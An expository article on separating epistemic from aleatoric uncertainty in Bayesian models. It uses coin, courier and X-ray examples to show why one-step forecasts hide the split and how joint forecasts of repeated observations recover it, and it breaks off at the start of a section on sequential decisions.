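# Epistemic versus aleatoric uncertainty in sequential decisions: why a forecast of the next observation can fail to separate them

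## Reducible and irreducible uncertainty in a Bayesian model

Researchers in statistics, engineering and machine learning divide the uncertainty in a prediction into two parts. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the process that generates the data, and further observations can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about an outcome that would remain even if we knew that process fully. A doctor who has given a new drug to five patients does not know its recovery rate, and treating more patients would help the doctor estimate it more precisely. But even a doctor who knew the exact rate could not say whether the next patient will recover.

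Even odds can express either reducible or irreducible uncertainty. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases. They can look the word up in a dictionary and learn that it means head, but no amount of study will tell them how a fair coin will land on the next toss.

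The difference between reducible and irreducible uncertainty matters to anyone who chooses repeatedly and learns from the results. Two options can have the same forecast for their next result even though a single trial would reveal almost everything about one and nothing new about the other. Someone who looks only at the forecast has no reason to prefer either. Explaining why requires a few definitions from Bayesian statistics, which represents a person's knowledge as a probability distribution that changes as data arrive.

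### Origin of the terms

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" originally referred to two interpretations of probability. Aleatoric probability is the stable frequency of an event, and epistemic probability is a degree of belief. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) takes this distinction from Ian Hacking's 1975 work and traces how the terms came to be used in modelling.

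Risk analysts put the distinction to practical use. Hora (1996), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in probability elicitation*, discussed how to question experts about quantities that nobody can measure precisely, with hazardous-waste disposal as the main example. Hora held that the goals of the risk assessment determine which class an uncertainty falls into. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, left the classification to the modeller. They called an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (the engineers' spelling) if the modeller sees none.

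The split therefore depends on the model. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, by a panel on earthquake hazard and published by the National Academies Press, gives an example. An analyst can treat earthquakes in a region as random events with a steady rate, or can model separate faults whose number, position and stress are unknown. The total uncertainty about future earthquakes is about the same in both models, but far more of it is epistemic in the fault model.

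In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) write that some machine-learning researchers were using the terms by 2012, and they trace the terms' popularity to papers by Gal, Kendall and others in 2016 and 2017. They object that the field now uses each term for several different quantities. The most common definitions are Bayesian.

### Parameter, posterior and forecast

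A Bayesian model starts from a parameter, θ, an unknown quantity that fixes the distribution of each observation. For a coin, θ is the chance of heads. The prior is a probability distribution over θ that expresses belief before any data. Once data arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior at each value of θ by the probability which that value gave to the data, and then rescales so that the total is one:

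p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) × p(data | θ)

Updating the prior with the data gives the posterior. A narrow posterior leaves a small range of plausible values for θ, so epistemic uncertainty is low. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) point out that the data contain no true value of epistemic uncertainty to check an estimate against. Epistemic uncertainty is a property of the learner and varies with the prior and the range of models the learner considers.

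The one-step predictive distribution is the forecast of the single next observation. It is an average over the posterior:

p(next | data) = ∫ p(next | θ) p(θ | data) dθ

The model's forecast is the average of the forecasts from each value of θ, weighted by posterior probability. Suppose the prior is uniform, meaning that every chance of heads between 0 and 1 seems equally likely before any toss. After h heads and t tails, the posterior is proportional to θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ, and averaging θ over it gives (h + 1)/(h + t + 2) as the probability of heads on the next toss. This probability is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after a single head, and 1/2 again after five heads and five tails.

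Averaging over θ loses information because, for a yes/no outcome, the forecast is a single number that many different posteriors share. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the forecast is 1/2 both under complete ignorance about θ and under complete certainty that the coin is fair.

### Two ways to divide the total

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty means going back to the posterior. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out two standard ways to do it. One uses the law of total variance. For the next observation Y,

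Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ])

where the outer expectation and the outer variance run over the posterior. E[Var(Y | θ)] is the aleatoric part: hold θ fixed, take the variance that Y still has, and average the result over θ. Var(E[Y | θ]) is the epistemic part, the amount by which the mean of Y shifts from one plausible θ to another.

The other split uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. A yes/no outcome with probability p has entropy −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), in bits. This is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 at even odds. The split is

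H(Y) = E[H(Y | θ)] + I(Y; θ)

In the entropy split, the expected entropy of Y given θ is the aleatoric part, and the mutual information between Y and θ, I(Y; θ), is the epistemic part. Mutual information is how much learning θ reduces the entropy of Y on average. It is also how much seeing Y reduces the entropy of θ on average, so it is relevant to how much we would learn from an observation. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) call the entropy split the most widely used, but they use the variance split.

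A coin with a uniform prior on its chance of heads, θ, is an easy example. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, a toss has variance θ(1 − θ) for a given θ. The average of this over θ from 0 to 1 is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, which is the aleatoric part. The mean of a toss is θ, which has variance 1/12 under the uniform prior, and this is the epistemic part. The two add up to 1/4, the variance of a toss with even odds. In entropy terms, the total is 1 bit, about 0.72 aleatoric and 0.28 epistemic.

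| Belief about the coin | Forecast of heads | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Expected entropy given θ (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior, no tosses | 1/2 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| After 5 heads and 5 tails | 1/2 | 0.231 | 0.019 | 0.942 | 0.058 |
| After 50 heads and 50 tails | 1/2 | 0.248 | 0.002 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Certainty that the coin is fair | 1/2 | 0.250 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

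The forecast, the total variance and the total entropy are the same in every row, and only the division of the variance and entropy into epistemic and aleatoric parts changes. The aleatoric figures go up as data arrive because they are averages over the posterior, which before the first toss still includes heavily biased coins, whose tosses are easy to predict. With more data, the aleatoric variance settles at θ(1 − θ) for the actual coin. For this reason, Bickford Smith and colleagues treat the expected entropy computed from finite data as only an estimate of the entropy that would remain with unlimited data.

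Whether to use variance or entropy depends on the penalty for a wrong prediction. Bickford Smith and colleagues, drawing on a 1998 result of Dawid's, show that variance suits a forecaster who must give a single number and is scored by squared error, while entropy suits one who must give a whole distribution and is scored by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) adds that the variance and entropy splits roughly correspond when every θ gives a nearly normal distribution with about the same variance, and differ otherwise.

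The variance split can put epistemic uncertainty at zero even when the mutual information is positive. Suppose a gauge's readings centre on zero with a standard deviation of either 1 or 3, at even odds. The total variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, and the variance split counts all of it as aleatoric because the mean is zero either way. Yet a single reading of 6 would almost rule out the smaller deviation, so the mutual information between the reading and the standard deviation is above zero.

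### The normal model

In one model, observations follow a normal distribution around an unknown mean θ, with noise variance w. The belief about θ is also normal, with mean m and variance v. The forecast of the next observation is then normal with mean m and variance v + w, where v is epistemic and w is aleatoric. Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) use this model in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* to show that a one-step forecast does not separate v from w because only their sum appears in it.

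The updating rule follows from Bayes' rule. When an observation y arrives, the belief, proportional to exp(−(θ − m)²/2v), gets multiplied by the probability of y, proportional to exp(−(y − θ)²/2w). The exponent of the product is still quadratic in θ, so the posterior is still normal. Collecting the terms in θ² shows that the inverse variances add, and the terms in θ then fix the new mean:

1/v′ = 1/v + 1/w, or equivalently v′ = vw/(v + w)

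m′ = m + [v/(v + w)] (y − m)

The estimate moves a fraction v/(v + w) of the way to the observation, so a noisy observation moves it little. After k observations the belief variance has fallen from v to vw/(w + kv), which approaches zero as k grows, while the noise variance w does not change.

Suppose a shopkeeper expects a courier to take 30 minutes on average, with v = 4 and w = 16. A delivery that takes 35 minutes moves the estimate to 31 and lowers v to 3.2. After four deliveries v is 2, after twelve it is 1, and after sixty it is 0.25. By then the variance of the forecast, v + w, has fallen from 20 to 16.25, and it will never fall below 16.

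A new courier keeps steadier times than the familiar one (w = 4), but the shopkeeper has little experience with the new courier (v = 16). The forecast has mean 30 and variance 20, the same as the initial forecast for the familiar courier. But a 35-minute delivery now moves the estimate to 34 and reduces v from 16 to 3.2. One observation lowers the belief variance by v²/(v + w), which is 0.8 for the familiar courier and 12.8 for the new one. Before the delivery, this is also the variance of the change it will make to the estimate. The mutual information between the next delivery time and θ is ½ log₂(1 + v/w), which is 0.16 bits for the familiar courier and 1.16 bits for the new one.

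Two features of this model do not hold in every model. First, v falls with the number of observations, whatever their values, so a surprising delivery reduces v as much as an ordinary one does. Second, the model takes w as given. A shopkeeper who also had to learn how erratic a courier is would have epistemic uncertainty about the noise, as with the gauge.

### Exchangeable sequences and the long run

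Epistemic uncertainty can be described in terms of observations alone, without mentioning θ, by using the idea of exchangeability. A sequence is exchangeable if its joint probability does not depend on the order of the observations. Tosses of the coin with a uniform prior are exchangeable. For example, the sequence heads, heads, tails has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and heads, tails, heads has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. The tosses are not independent, however, since each result changes the forecast of the next.

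Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence has the form of a Bayesian model. That is, there is a parameter θ, with a probability distribution over it, such that the observations are independent draws from one distribution once θ is fixed. This can fail for finite sequences. If two cards, a 0 and a 1, are dealt in random order, the pair is exchangeable, but no such θ exists, because the first card determines the second and a third card marked 0 or 1 could not differ from both.

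By the theorem, the share of heads over an endless run of tosses converges to θ, so anyone who could see the whole run would know θ. Not knowing θ therefore amounts to not knowing the long run of future observations. Mittal and colleagues conclude that simulating an endless future one observation at a time, with each conditioned on those before it, is equivalent to drawing θ from the posterior. They call this simulation multi-step inference.

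The normal model shows how the simulation separates the two parts. The average of T future observations has variance v + w/T, which approaches v as T grows because the noise averages out. For the familiar courier, with v = 4 and w = 16, the variance is 20 for one delivery, 5 for the average of sixteen and 4.04 for the average of four hundred.

The variance v also appears in the joint predictive distribution, the forecast of several future observations together. Any two future observations in the normal model have covariance v, because θ is the only thing they share. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warned engineers that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that an analyst who gets the type of uncertainty wrong may miss the dependence. For example, bolts from a batch of unknown quality tend to all hold or all fail. A forecast for a single bolt contains no covariance,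 so it doesn't show this shared risk.

De Finetti regarded all uncertainty as lack of knowledge, according to the committee whose earthquake method the National Academies Press panel reviewed. The committee still cited his theorem as a foundation for the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The panel was unconvinced, because the theorem shows how to combine the two into a total but not how to separate them in practice. The theorem also rests on an assumption that can fail. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example, someone replaces a coin partway through the tosses, and the earlier results are then little help in predicting the later ones.

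### Decisions that follow one another

The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty makes no difference to a single bet. The National Academies Press panel observed that a rational person should accept the same odds on a coin before the flip, when the uncertainty is aleatory, and after the flip but before seeing the result, when it is epistemic. The distinction matters when the estimate can change in time to affect something later. In the panel's example, the owner of a completed building must strengthen it at great cost if the estimated earthquake hazard rises above a legal limit, but gains only a little if the estimate falls. The owner therefore has reason to care, when building, how far the estimate may move. In the normal model, one more observation changes the estimate by an amount with variance v²/(v + w), which the forecast alone does not determine.

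The standard setting for such choices is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A decision-maker repeatedly picks among options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown, and sees only the reward of the arm picked. An editor deciding which headline to show each visitor faces this problem.

Regret measures a chooser's performance as the expected reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. If the best arm has an average reward of 0.6, choosing an arm with an average reward of 0.5 for twenty rounds adds 2 to the regret. Some regret is necessary to find out which arm is best.

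In each round, Thompson sampling draws one value of θ, which covers all the arms, from the posterior and picks the arm that is best under that value. It then updates the posterior with the reward. An arm with an uncertain average sometimes gets a high draw and is tried, while an arm that has clearly done badly rarely is. The rule uses epistemic uncertainty without planning later decisions. In the normal model, the draw for each arm has variance v, with no noise variance added.

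In active learning, the reward is a better model. Depeweg and colleagues describe active learning as collecting data step by step to maximize the final gain in predictive performance. Typically a learner has many unlabelled examples, such as medical scans, but the budget covers expert labels for only a few, so it must choose which to send. One common rule is to pick the example whose label has the highest mutual information with θ.

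## Two coins with the same chance of heads

Coin A is an ordinary fair coin. Coin B has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, and nobody has checked which. The posterior for coin A puts all its weight on θ = 1/2. The posterior for coin B puts half its weight on θ = 0 and half on θ = 1. Averaging over θ gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss of either coin.

The uncertainty about coin A is all aleatoric, since no number of tosses will make the next one easier to predict. The uncertainty about coin B is all epistemic, because a single toss shows which faces the coin has and makes every later toss certain. A player who wants heads and will choose again therefore has a reason to try coin B, but can't learn this from the forecasts for the next toss, which are the same for both coins.

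The coins come apart when someone forecasts two tosses together. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, set out the forecasts for one toss and for two:

| Outcome | Coin A | Coin B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the next toss | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Heads, then heads | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Heads, then tails | 1/4 | 0 |
| Tails, then heads | 1/4 | 0 |
| Tails, then tails | 1/4 | 1/2 |

For either coin, the probabilities of the two outcomes that begin with heads add up to 1/2, and so do those of the two that end with heads. The forecast for each toss on its own is therefore the same for both coins, and only the correlation between the tosses differs.

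The same is true when the odds are uneven. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters consider the same coin. The first is sure that its chance of heads is 2/3. The second thinks there is a 2/3 probability that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 probability that it always lands tails. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on the next toss. But the probability of n tails in a row is (1/3)ⁿ for the first forecaster and 1/3 for the second, however large n is. For five tosses, that is 1/243 against 1/3.

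### What one forecast leaves open

The coins are extreme cases of a general fact about yes/no outcomes. Given θ, the probability of heads is θ, so averaging over the posterior gives

P(heads) = ∫ θ p(θ | data) dθ = E[θ]

The forecast is the mean of the posterior over θ, the coin's chance of heads, so every posterior with the same mean produces the same forecast. A 70% forecast of heads is consistent with certainty that θ is 0.7, with belief spread uniformly from 0.6 to 0.8, and with a 70% belief that the coin has two heads and a 30% belief that it has two tails.

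The forecast does not limit how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. Let m be the forecast probability of heads. The total variance of the toss is m(1 − m), and the epistemic part is Var(θ) = E[θ²] − m². Since θ lies between 0 and 1, θ² is at most θ, so E[θ²] is at most m and Var(θ) is at most m(1 − m), the whole variance. A posterior concentrated at m has no epistemic variance, a posterior with mean m and all its weight on 0 and 1 has the maximum, and mixtures of the two give every value in between.

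More data of the same kind may not help someone distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty if they see each case only once. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that reads X-rays and assigns many scans a 50% chance of needing a cast. It may be that every one of these scans is ambiguous, or that half clearly call for a cast, half clearly do not, and the model cannot tell which are which. If each scan comes with one label, half of the labels are positive in both situations, and no number of scans will distinguish the two.

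In the X-ray example, the distribution of θ describes a group of cases that look alike to the model, whereas the posterior for coin B describes one person's belief about one coin. The same algebra applies to both, and it also explains why a good forecasting record does not show which kind of uncertainty a forecaster has. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so the events it rates at 50%, for example, happen half of the time. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) point out in *Experts Don't Cheat* that a calibrated forecaster may give a coin even odds because the coin is fair, or because the forecaster cannot distinguish between coins with opposite biases.

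### What a second observation adds

Two tosses of the same coin are independent once θ is fixed, so the probability of two heads given θ is θ². Averaging over the posterior gives P(two heads) = E[θ²], and therefore

P(two heads) − P(heads)² = E[θ²] − (E[θ])² = Var(θ)

For coin A the difference is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, and for coin B it is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. For a coin with a uniform prior it is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, which equals the epistemic variance computed from the law of total variance.

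Johnson and colleagues use an equivalent formula that shows where the difference comes from. Dividing the probability of two heads by the probability of one gives the forecast of heads after a head, so

Var(θ) = P(heads) × [P(heads after a head) − P(heads)]

The epistemic variance is the forecast multiplied by the amount one head would raise it. With the uniform prior, a head raises the forecast from 1/2 to 2/3, so the variance is 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. A head raises the forecast for coin B from 1/2 to 1 and doesn't change the forecast for coin A.

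The same reasoning works for any numerical observation with a finite variance. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be two future observations that are independent given θ, each with mean E[Y | θ]. Then E[Y₁Y₂] is the average of (E[Y | θ])² over the posterior, and subtracting the product of the two means leaves

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = Var(E[Y | θ])

The covariance between two observations is the epistemic part of the variance of one observation. The aleatoric part is that variance minus the covariance. A joint forecast of two observations is therefore enough to calculate both parts without referring to θ.

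Like the variance split, however, covariance misses epistemic uncertainty about anything other than the mean. Two readings of the gauge with a standard deviation of either 1 or 3 have zero covariance but are not independent, because a large first reading makes a large second one more likely. The squared readings average 1 or 9, depending on the standard deviation, so their covariance is 16, the variance of a quantity equally likely to be 1 or 9.

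A stricter test catches every case: the joint forecast of two observations is the product of the two single forecasts exactly when the posterior leaves no doubt about the outcome distribution. To prove this, pick any set S of possible outcomes and let q(θ) be the probability, given θ, that an observation falls in S. Replace each observation with a 1 if it falls in S and a 0 if it does not. The covariance formula then gives

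P(both in S) − P(one in S)² = Var(q(θ))

If the joint forecast is a product, the left side is zero for every S. Then q(θ) does not vary over the posterior, so the probability of every set of outcomes is settled. (For numerical outcomes, it is enough to check the sets "at most r" for every rational number r, and there are only countably many of these.) Conversely, if the outcome distribution is settled, the observations are independent draws from it and the joint forecast is a product. The test concerns the outcome distribution rather than θ itself, because no data can distinguish two values of θ that give the same outcome distribution.

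Two observations also solve the problem of the ambiguous X-rays. Suppose two doctors independently label each scan, with 1 for a cast and 0 for none. As Ahdritz and colleagues explain, ambiguous scans produce the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often, while a mixture of clear cases produces only 00 and 11. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, make the same argument about a large collection of coins, each tossed twice. If about a quarter of the coins show each of the four results, nearly all of them must be close to fair, because substantial variation in bias would produce too many matching pairs. Someone who sees one of these coins land heads twice should still believe it is close to fair.

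Johnson and colleagues prove a version of this result for forecasts. If a model's forecasts of pairs of answers are calibrated, the forecast covariance between the two answers equals the covariance of the true probabilities across the cases the model does not distinguish. They apply this by training neural networks on pairs of answers. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) extends the idea to numerical answers and adds that a model trained on one answer per question can estimate only the total uncertainty.

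The repeated observations must have the same θ, and some observations can't be repeated. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of health outcomes, which happen once per patient. Observing a second patient with the same symptoms doesn't count as a repeat if the two patients differ in ways that the model's inputs don't capture.

Dependence can matter even to someone who decides only once. In another example from Wen and colleagues, a website recommends two of four films to a customer and succeeds if the customer likes at least one. The customer is equally likely to be either of two types. One type is almost certain to like film 1 and dislike film 2, and the other type the reverse. One type has a 73% chance of liking film 3 and a 50% chance of liking film 4, and the other type the reverse. Individually, films 3 and 4 look better, with an average chance of 62% against 50% for films 1 and 2.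 But recommending films 1 and 2 succeeds almost every time, while films 3 and 4 both fail with more than 13% of customers. The covariance between liking film 1 and liking film 2 is about −1/4. It can be negative because the observations concern different films, whose chances move in opposite directions as the type changes. The website needs a joint forecast even though it has no later choices to plan.

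### What longer runs of tosses reveal

A joint forecast of two tosses is enough to detect epistemic uncertainty about a coin and to measure the variance of θ, but it does not usually determine the whole posterior. The probability that k tosses all land heads is E[θᵏ], the k-th moment of θ, so a joint forecast of n tosses gives the first n moments. It gives nothing more, because a sequence with h heads and n − h tails has probability E[θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ], which expands into moments no higher than the n-th. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) notes the same limit for data in which each case has a fixed number of trials, even when the distribution of the data is known exactly.

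Three posteriors with mean 1/2 and variance 1/12 show how the differences emerge. The first is uniform from 0 to 1. The second puts equal weight on 0.211 and 0.789. The third is lopsided, with weight 1/4 on 0 and 3/4 on 2/3.

| Posterior for θ | One head | Two heads | Three heads | Four heads | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.200 | 0.279 |
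| 0.211 or 0.789, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.194 | 0.256 |
| 0 (weight 1/4) or 2/3 (weight 3/4) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 0.148 | 0.311 |

Three tosses are enough to distinguish the lopsided posterior from the other two, but distinguishing the uniform posterior from the one on 0.211 and 0.789 takes four. All three have the same variance split, which depends only on the first two moments, but their entropy splits differ because the mutual information between the next toss and θ depends on the whole shape of the posterior. Ahdritz and colleagues accordingly find that two labels per case are enough to split the uncertainty for a measure based on squared error, while other measures may need more for a good approximation.

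Coins A and B are exceptions, since a forecast of two tosses determines their posteriors completely. If the variance of θ is zero, θ is known exactly. If heads followed by tails has probability zero, then θ(1 − θ) averages to zero, which can happen only if θ is always 0 or 1.

The task is also easier when the number of possible values of θ is limited. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022) credits Henry Teicher with showing in 1963 that 2m − 1 tosses are enough to determine a distribution over m possible biases. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, prove the corresponding result for outcomes of any kind. A joint forecast of 2m − 1 observations distinguishes a mixture of m outcome distributions from every other mixture of m or fewer. For every m, there are mixtures that 2m − 2 observations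 cannot distinguish in this way. In the table, the two posteriors with two possible biases agree on two tosses but differ on three, as the theorem requires. The uniform posterior can match one of them for three tosses because it has infinitely many possible biases.

Without such a limit, we learn the shape of the distribution slowly. Tian and colleagues consider records of whether each of a million people caught flu in each of five years. These records are enough to estimate the first five moments of the distribution of yearly risk across the population. With t observations per person and a large enough population, their method recovers the distribution to within an error of order 1/t. The error is the average distance that probability would have to move to turn the estimate into the true distribution. No method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(4t), however many people the records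 cover. For five years of data, this lower bound is 0.05, or five percentage points of yearly risk.

### Forecasts for every possible history

One-step forecasts fail to separate the coins only when they are forecasts from the present alone. Suppose that someone has a rule which gives the probability of the next outcome after every possible history. The chain rule of probability turns it into a joint forecast:

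P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor is a one-step forecast. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) cites a theorem of Ionescu-Tulcea that extends this to infinite sequences, so a rule for forecasting the next observation after every possible history determines exactly one probability law for the whole sequence.

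The rule for coin A is to forecast heads with probability 1/2 after any sequence of tosses. The rule for coin B is to forecast heads with probability 1/2 before the first toss, and then to predict with certainty that every later toss will match the first. The two rules give the same forecast only before the first toss. For the coin with a uniform prior, the rule is to forecast heads with probability (h + 1)/(h + t + 2) after h heads and t tails, and this rule fully determines the prior.

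Someone who keeps only the current forecast and discards the rest of the rule loses information. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, describe how this happens with an ordinary neural network that gives even odds on whether a person will label a drawing "rabbit" or "duck". The obvious way to forecast two people's labels is to multiply the single forecasts, which gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. This is correct if the drawing is ambiguous. If instead the drawing has one right label that the network has not learned, the correct forecast has the same form as coin B's table, but multiplying gives the forecast for coin A.

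Some rules do not describe a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. For example, a rule might give even odds on the first toss and then predict that heads and tails will alternate. Two tosses would then have a covariance of −1/4. No posterior over θ can produce this, because the covariance would have to equal the variance of θ, which cannot be negative. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* allows for negative covariances in a trained model's forecasts. For repeated observations of the same thing, a negative covariance is a sign that the forecasts are not consistent with each other in the way Bayesian forecasts should be.

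### When the form of the noise is known

A forecast of a yes/no outcome is one number, but a forecast of a measurement is a probability curve, which can be enough to recover the posterior if the noise is known.

In the normal model, the simplest case, a shopkeeper who knows that a courier's noise variance w is 16 and sees a forecast with variance 20 can subtract to find that v is 4. A single forecast fails to separate v from w only when the shopkeeper does not know w.

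We can remove the noise from the forecast's whole distribution as well as from its variance. Suppose that an observation is θ plus independent noise. The characteristic function of a random quantity X is E[exp(isX)], where i is the square root of −1 and s is any real number. It determines the distribution of X, and the characteristic function of a sum of independent quantities is the product of theirs. Dividing the forecast's characteristic function by that of the noise therefore gives the characteristic function of the posterior, an operation called deconvolution. For normal noise with mean 0 and variance w, the divisor is exp(−ws²/2), which is never zero, so the division recovers a posterior of any shape.

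When the noise variance is unknown, the same forecast can have many explanations. *Identifiability of infinite location-scale Gaussian mixtures* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) starts from the identity that causes this. Adding normal noise of variance s to a normally distributed mean of variance t gives a normal distribution of variance s + t, so different splits of the same total give the same forecast.

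Nguyen and Nguyen also prove that the ambiguity can vanish under fairly mild conditions. If the mean and the variance both lie in bounded ranges, and the possible variances do not fill any interval, one forecast determines the whole joint belief about the mean and variance. A single known variance is a special case. The theorem does not cover the two couriers, whose forecasts are identical despite noise variances of 4 and 16, because a normal belief about a courier's average time has no bounds. If the shopkeeper were certain that both averages lay between 20 and 40 minutes, the two forecasts could not match exactly, although they might be very close.

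According to *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint*, a single forecast also determines the posterior when the outcome follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for the number of independent events in a fixed time. Suppose that calls to an office follow this model with an unknown hourly rate. Given the rate, the variance of the hourly count equals the rate, so the total variance is the average rate plus the variance of the rate. If the forecast has mean 4, a variance of 4 means that the rate is certain, while a variance of 7 means that the belief about the rate has variance 3.

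These calculations are correct only if the assumed noise is correct. If the shopkeeper believed that w was 4 when the courier's true noise variance was 16, subtraction would give v = 16 instead of 4, and the familiar courier would look like the new one. Similarly, if calls arrived in bursts, the office would seem uncertain about a rate that it knew. Capitao-Miniconi, Gassiat and Lehéricy (2024), in *Deconvolution of repeated measurements corrupted by unknown noise*, write that most work on deconvolution assumes the noise distribution is known and that this is unrealistic in practice.

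Measuring each thing twice removes the need for that assumption. In the normal model, two deliveries by the same courier have covariance v, and the difference between them has variance 2w because the courier's average cancels. This variance is 32 for the familiar courier and 8 for the new one. Capitao-Miniconi and colleagues prove much more generally that the joint distribution of two measurements determines the distributions of both the quantity measured and the errors, up to a constant shift, if the two errors are independent of each other and of the quantity, and very large values of the quantity are rare enough. The shift can't be determined because adding five minutes to every true time and subtracting five from every error leaves the measurements unchanged. Learning the distributions from data can still be slow, because the guaranteed estimation error falls only with the logarithm of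 the number of pairs.

### The cost of ignoring the dependence

Mittal and colleagues compare two ways of forecasting the next n observations from the same correct model. The joint forecast takes each observation into account when predicting the next. The product forecast applies the current one-step forecast n times, as if the observations were independent. They use the log score, the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, to measure how much information the forecaster loses by using the product forecast.

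By the chain rule, the difference between the two log scores is a sum of terms of the form

log [P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) / P(yᵢ)]

where every probability also takes account of the data already seen. The expected value of this term is the mutual information between the i-th observation and the observations before it. The expected gap is therefore

I(Y₂; Y₁) + I(Y₃; Y₁, Y₂) + … + I(Yₙ; Y₁, …, Yₙ₋₁)

Mutual information is never negative, so the product forecast cannot do better on average. It does equally well only if the observations are independent. By the two-observation test, this means the posterior leaves no uncertainty about the outcome distribution.

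For coin A the gap is zero. For coin B each toss after the first has an entropy of 1 bit under the one-step forecast and 0 bits once the first toss is known, so the gap is n − 1 bits. Equivalently, the joint forecast gives the actual sequence a probability of 1/2, while the product forecast gives it 1/2ⁿ. Over ten tosses the gap is 9 bits, a factor of 512 in probability. A coin with a uniform prior on its chance of heads has a gap of only about 1.55 bits over ten tosses, because each toss gives much less information about the others.

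Another way to write the gap relates it to the entropy split:

gap = n × I(Y; θ) − I(Y₁, …, Yₙ; θ)

The product forecast includes the full epistemic uncertainty, I(Y; θ), once for each of the n observations, as if earlier observations gave no information about θ. The joint forecast includes only the information that all n observations together can give about θ. For coin B, this is n bits in the product forecast and 1 bit in the joint forecast.

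In the normal model, the joint forecast of n observations has variance v + w for each observation and covariance v between any two. Its covariance matrix has the eigenvalue w + nv once and the eigenvalue w repeated n − 1 times, so its determinant is wⁿ⁻¹(w + nv). The covariance matrix of the product forecast has determinant (v + w)ⁿ. The expected gap is half the logarithm of the ratio of the determinants, which simplifies to

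½ [n ln(1 + v/w) − ln(1 + nv/w)]

This is in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The table compares two beliefs with the same one-step forecast, which has a variance of 1.

| Observations forecast together (n) | Gap for v = 0.9, w = 0.1 (nats) | Gap for v = 0.1, w = 0.9 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 111.7 | 4.0 |

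With one observation, the joint and product forecasts are the same, so there is no gap. By ten observations, the gap is about sixty times as large for the mostly epistemic belief as for the mostly aleatoric one. As n grows, the amount each further observation adds to the gap approaches ½ ln(1 + v/w), which is 1.15 nats when v is 0.9 and 0.05 nats when v is 0.1.

This loss affects someone who must predict or simulate several observations before seeing any of them, using only the current one-step forecast. A forecaster who issues a new one-step forecast after each real observation avoids it, because by the chain rule the log scores of those forecasts add up to the log score of the joint forecast.

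The theorem also assumes that the model is correct. A forecaster who mistakes coin A for coin B has perfect one-step forecasts before the first toss, and multiplying them would give perfect joint forecasts too. But the forecaster's own joint forecast gives zero probability to getting both heads and tails, so its log score is infinitely bad once both have occurred.

Mittal and colleagues checked whether the gap appears in trained models, which are never exactly correct. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on noisy points from randomly generated smooth curves, and scored their forecasts of 50 further points. Forecasts that used only the original data scored worse than forecasts that also used the earlier points among those 50.

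## Whether to try an unknown option when more choices will follow

Suppose a player earns 1 for each head and nothing for each tail. In every round, the player can either toss coin B, which has two heads or two tails with equal probability, or take a sure payment p. With only one round, the toss is worth 1/2 on average, so the player should toss only when p is below 1/2. With more rounds, the first toss also shows whether B has two heads, and therefore whether to toss it or take p in the remaining rounds.

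### The number of rounds left

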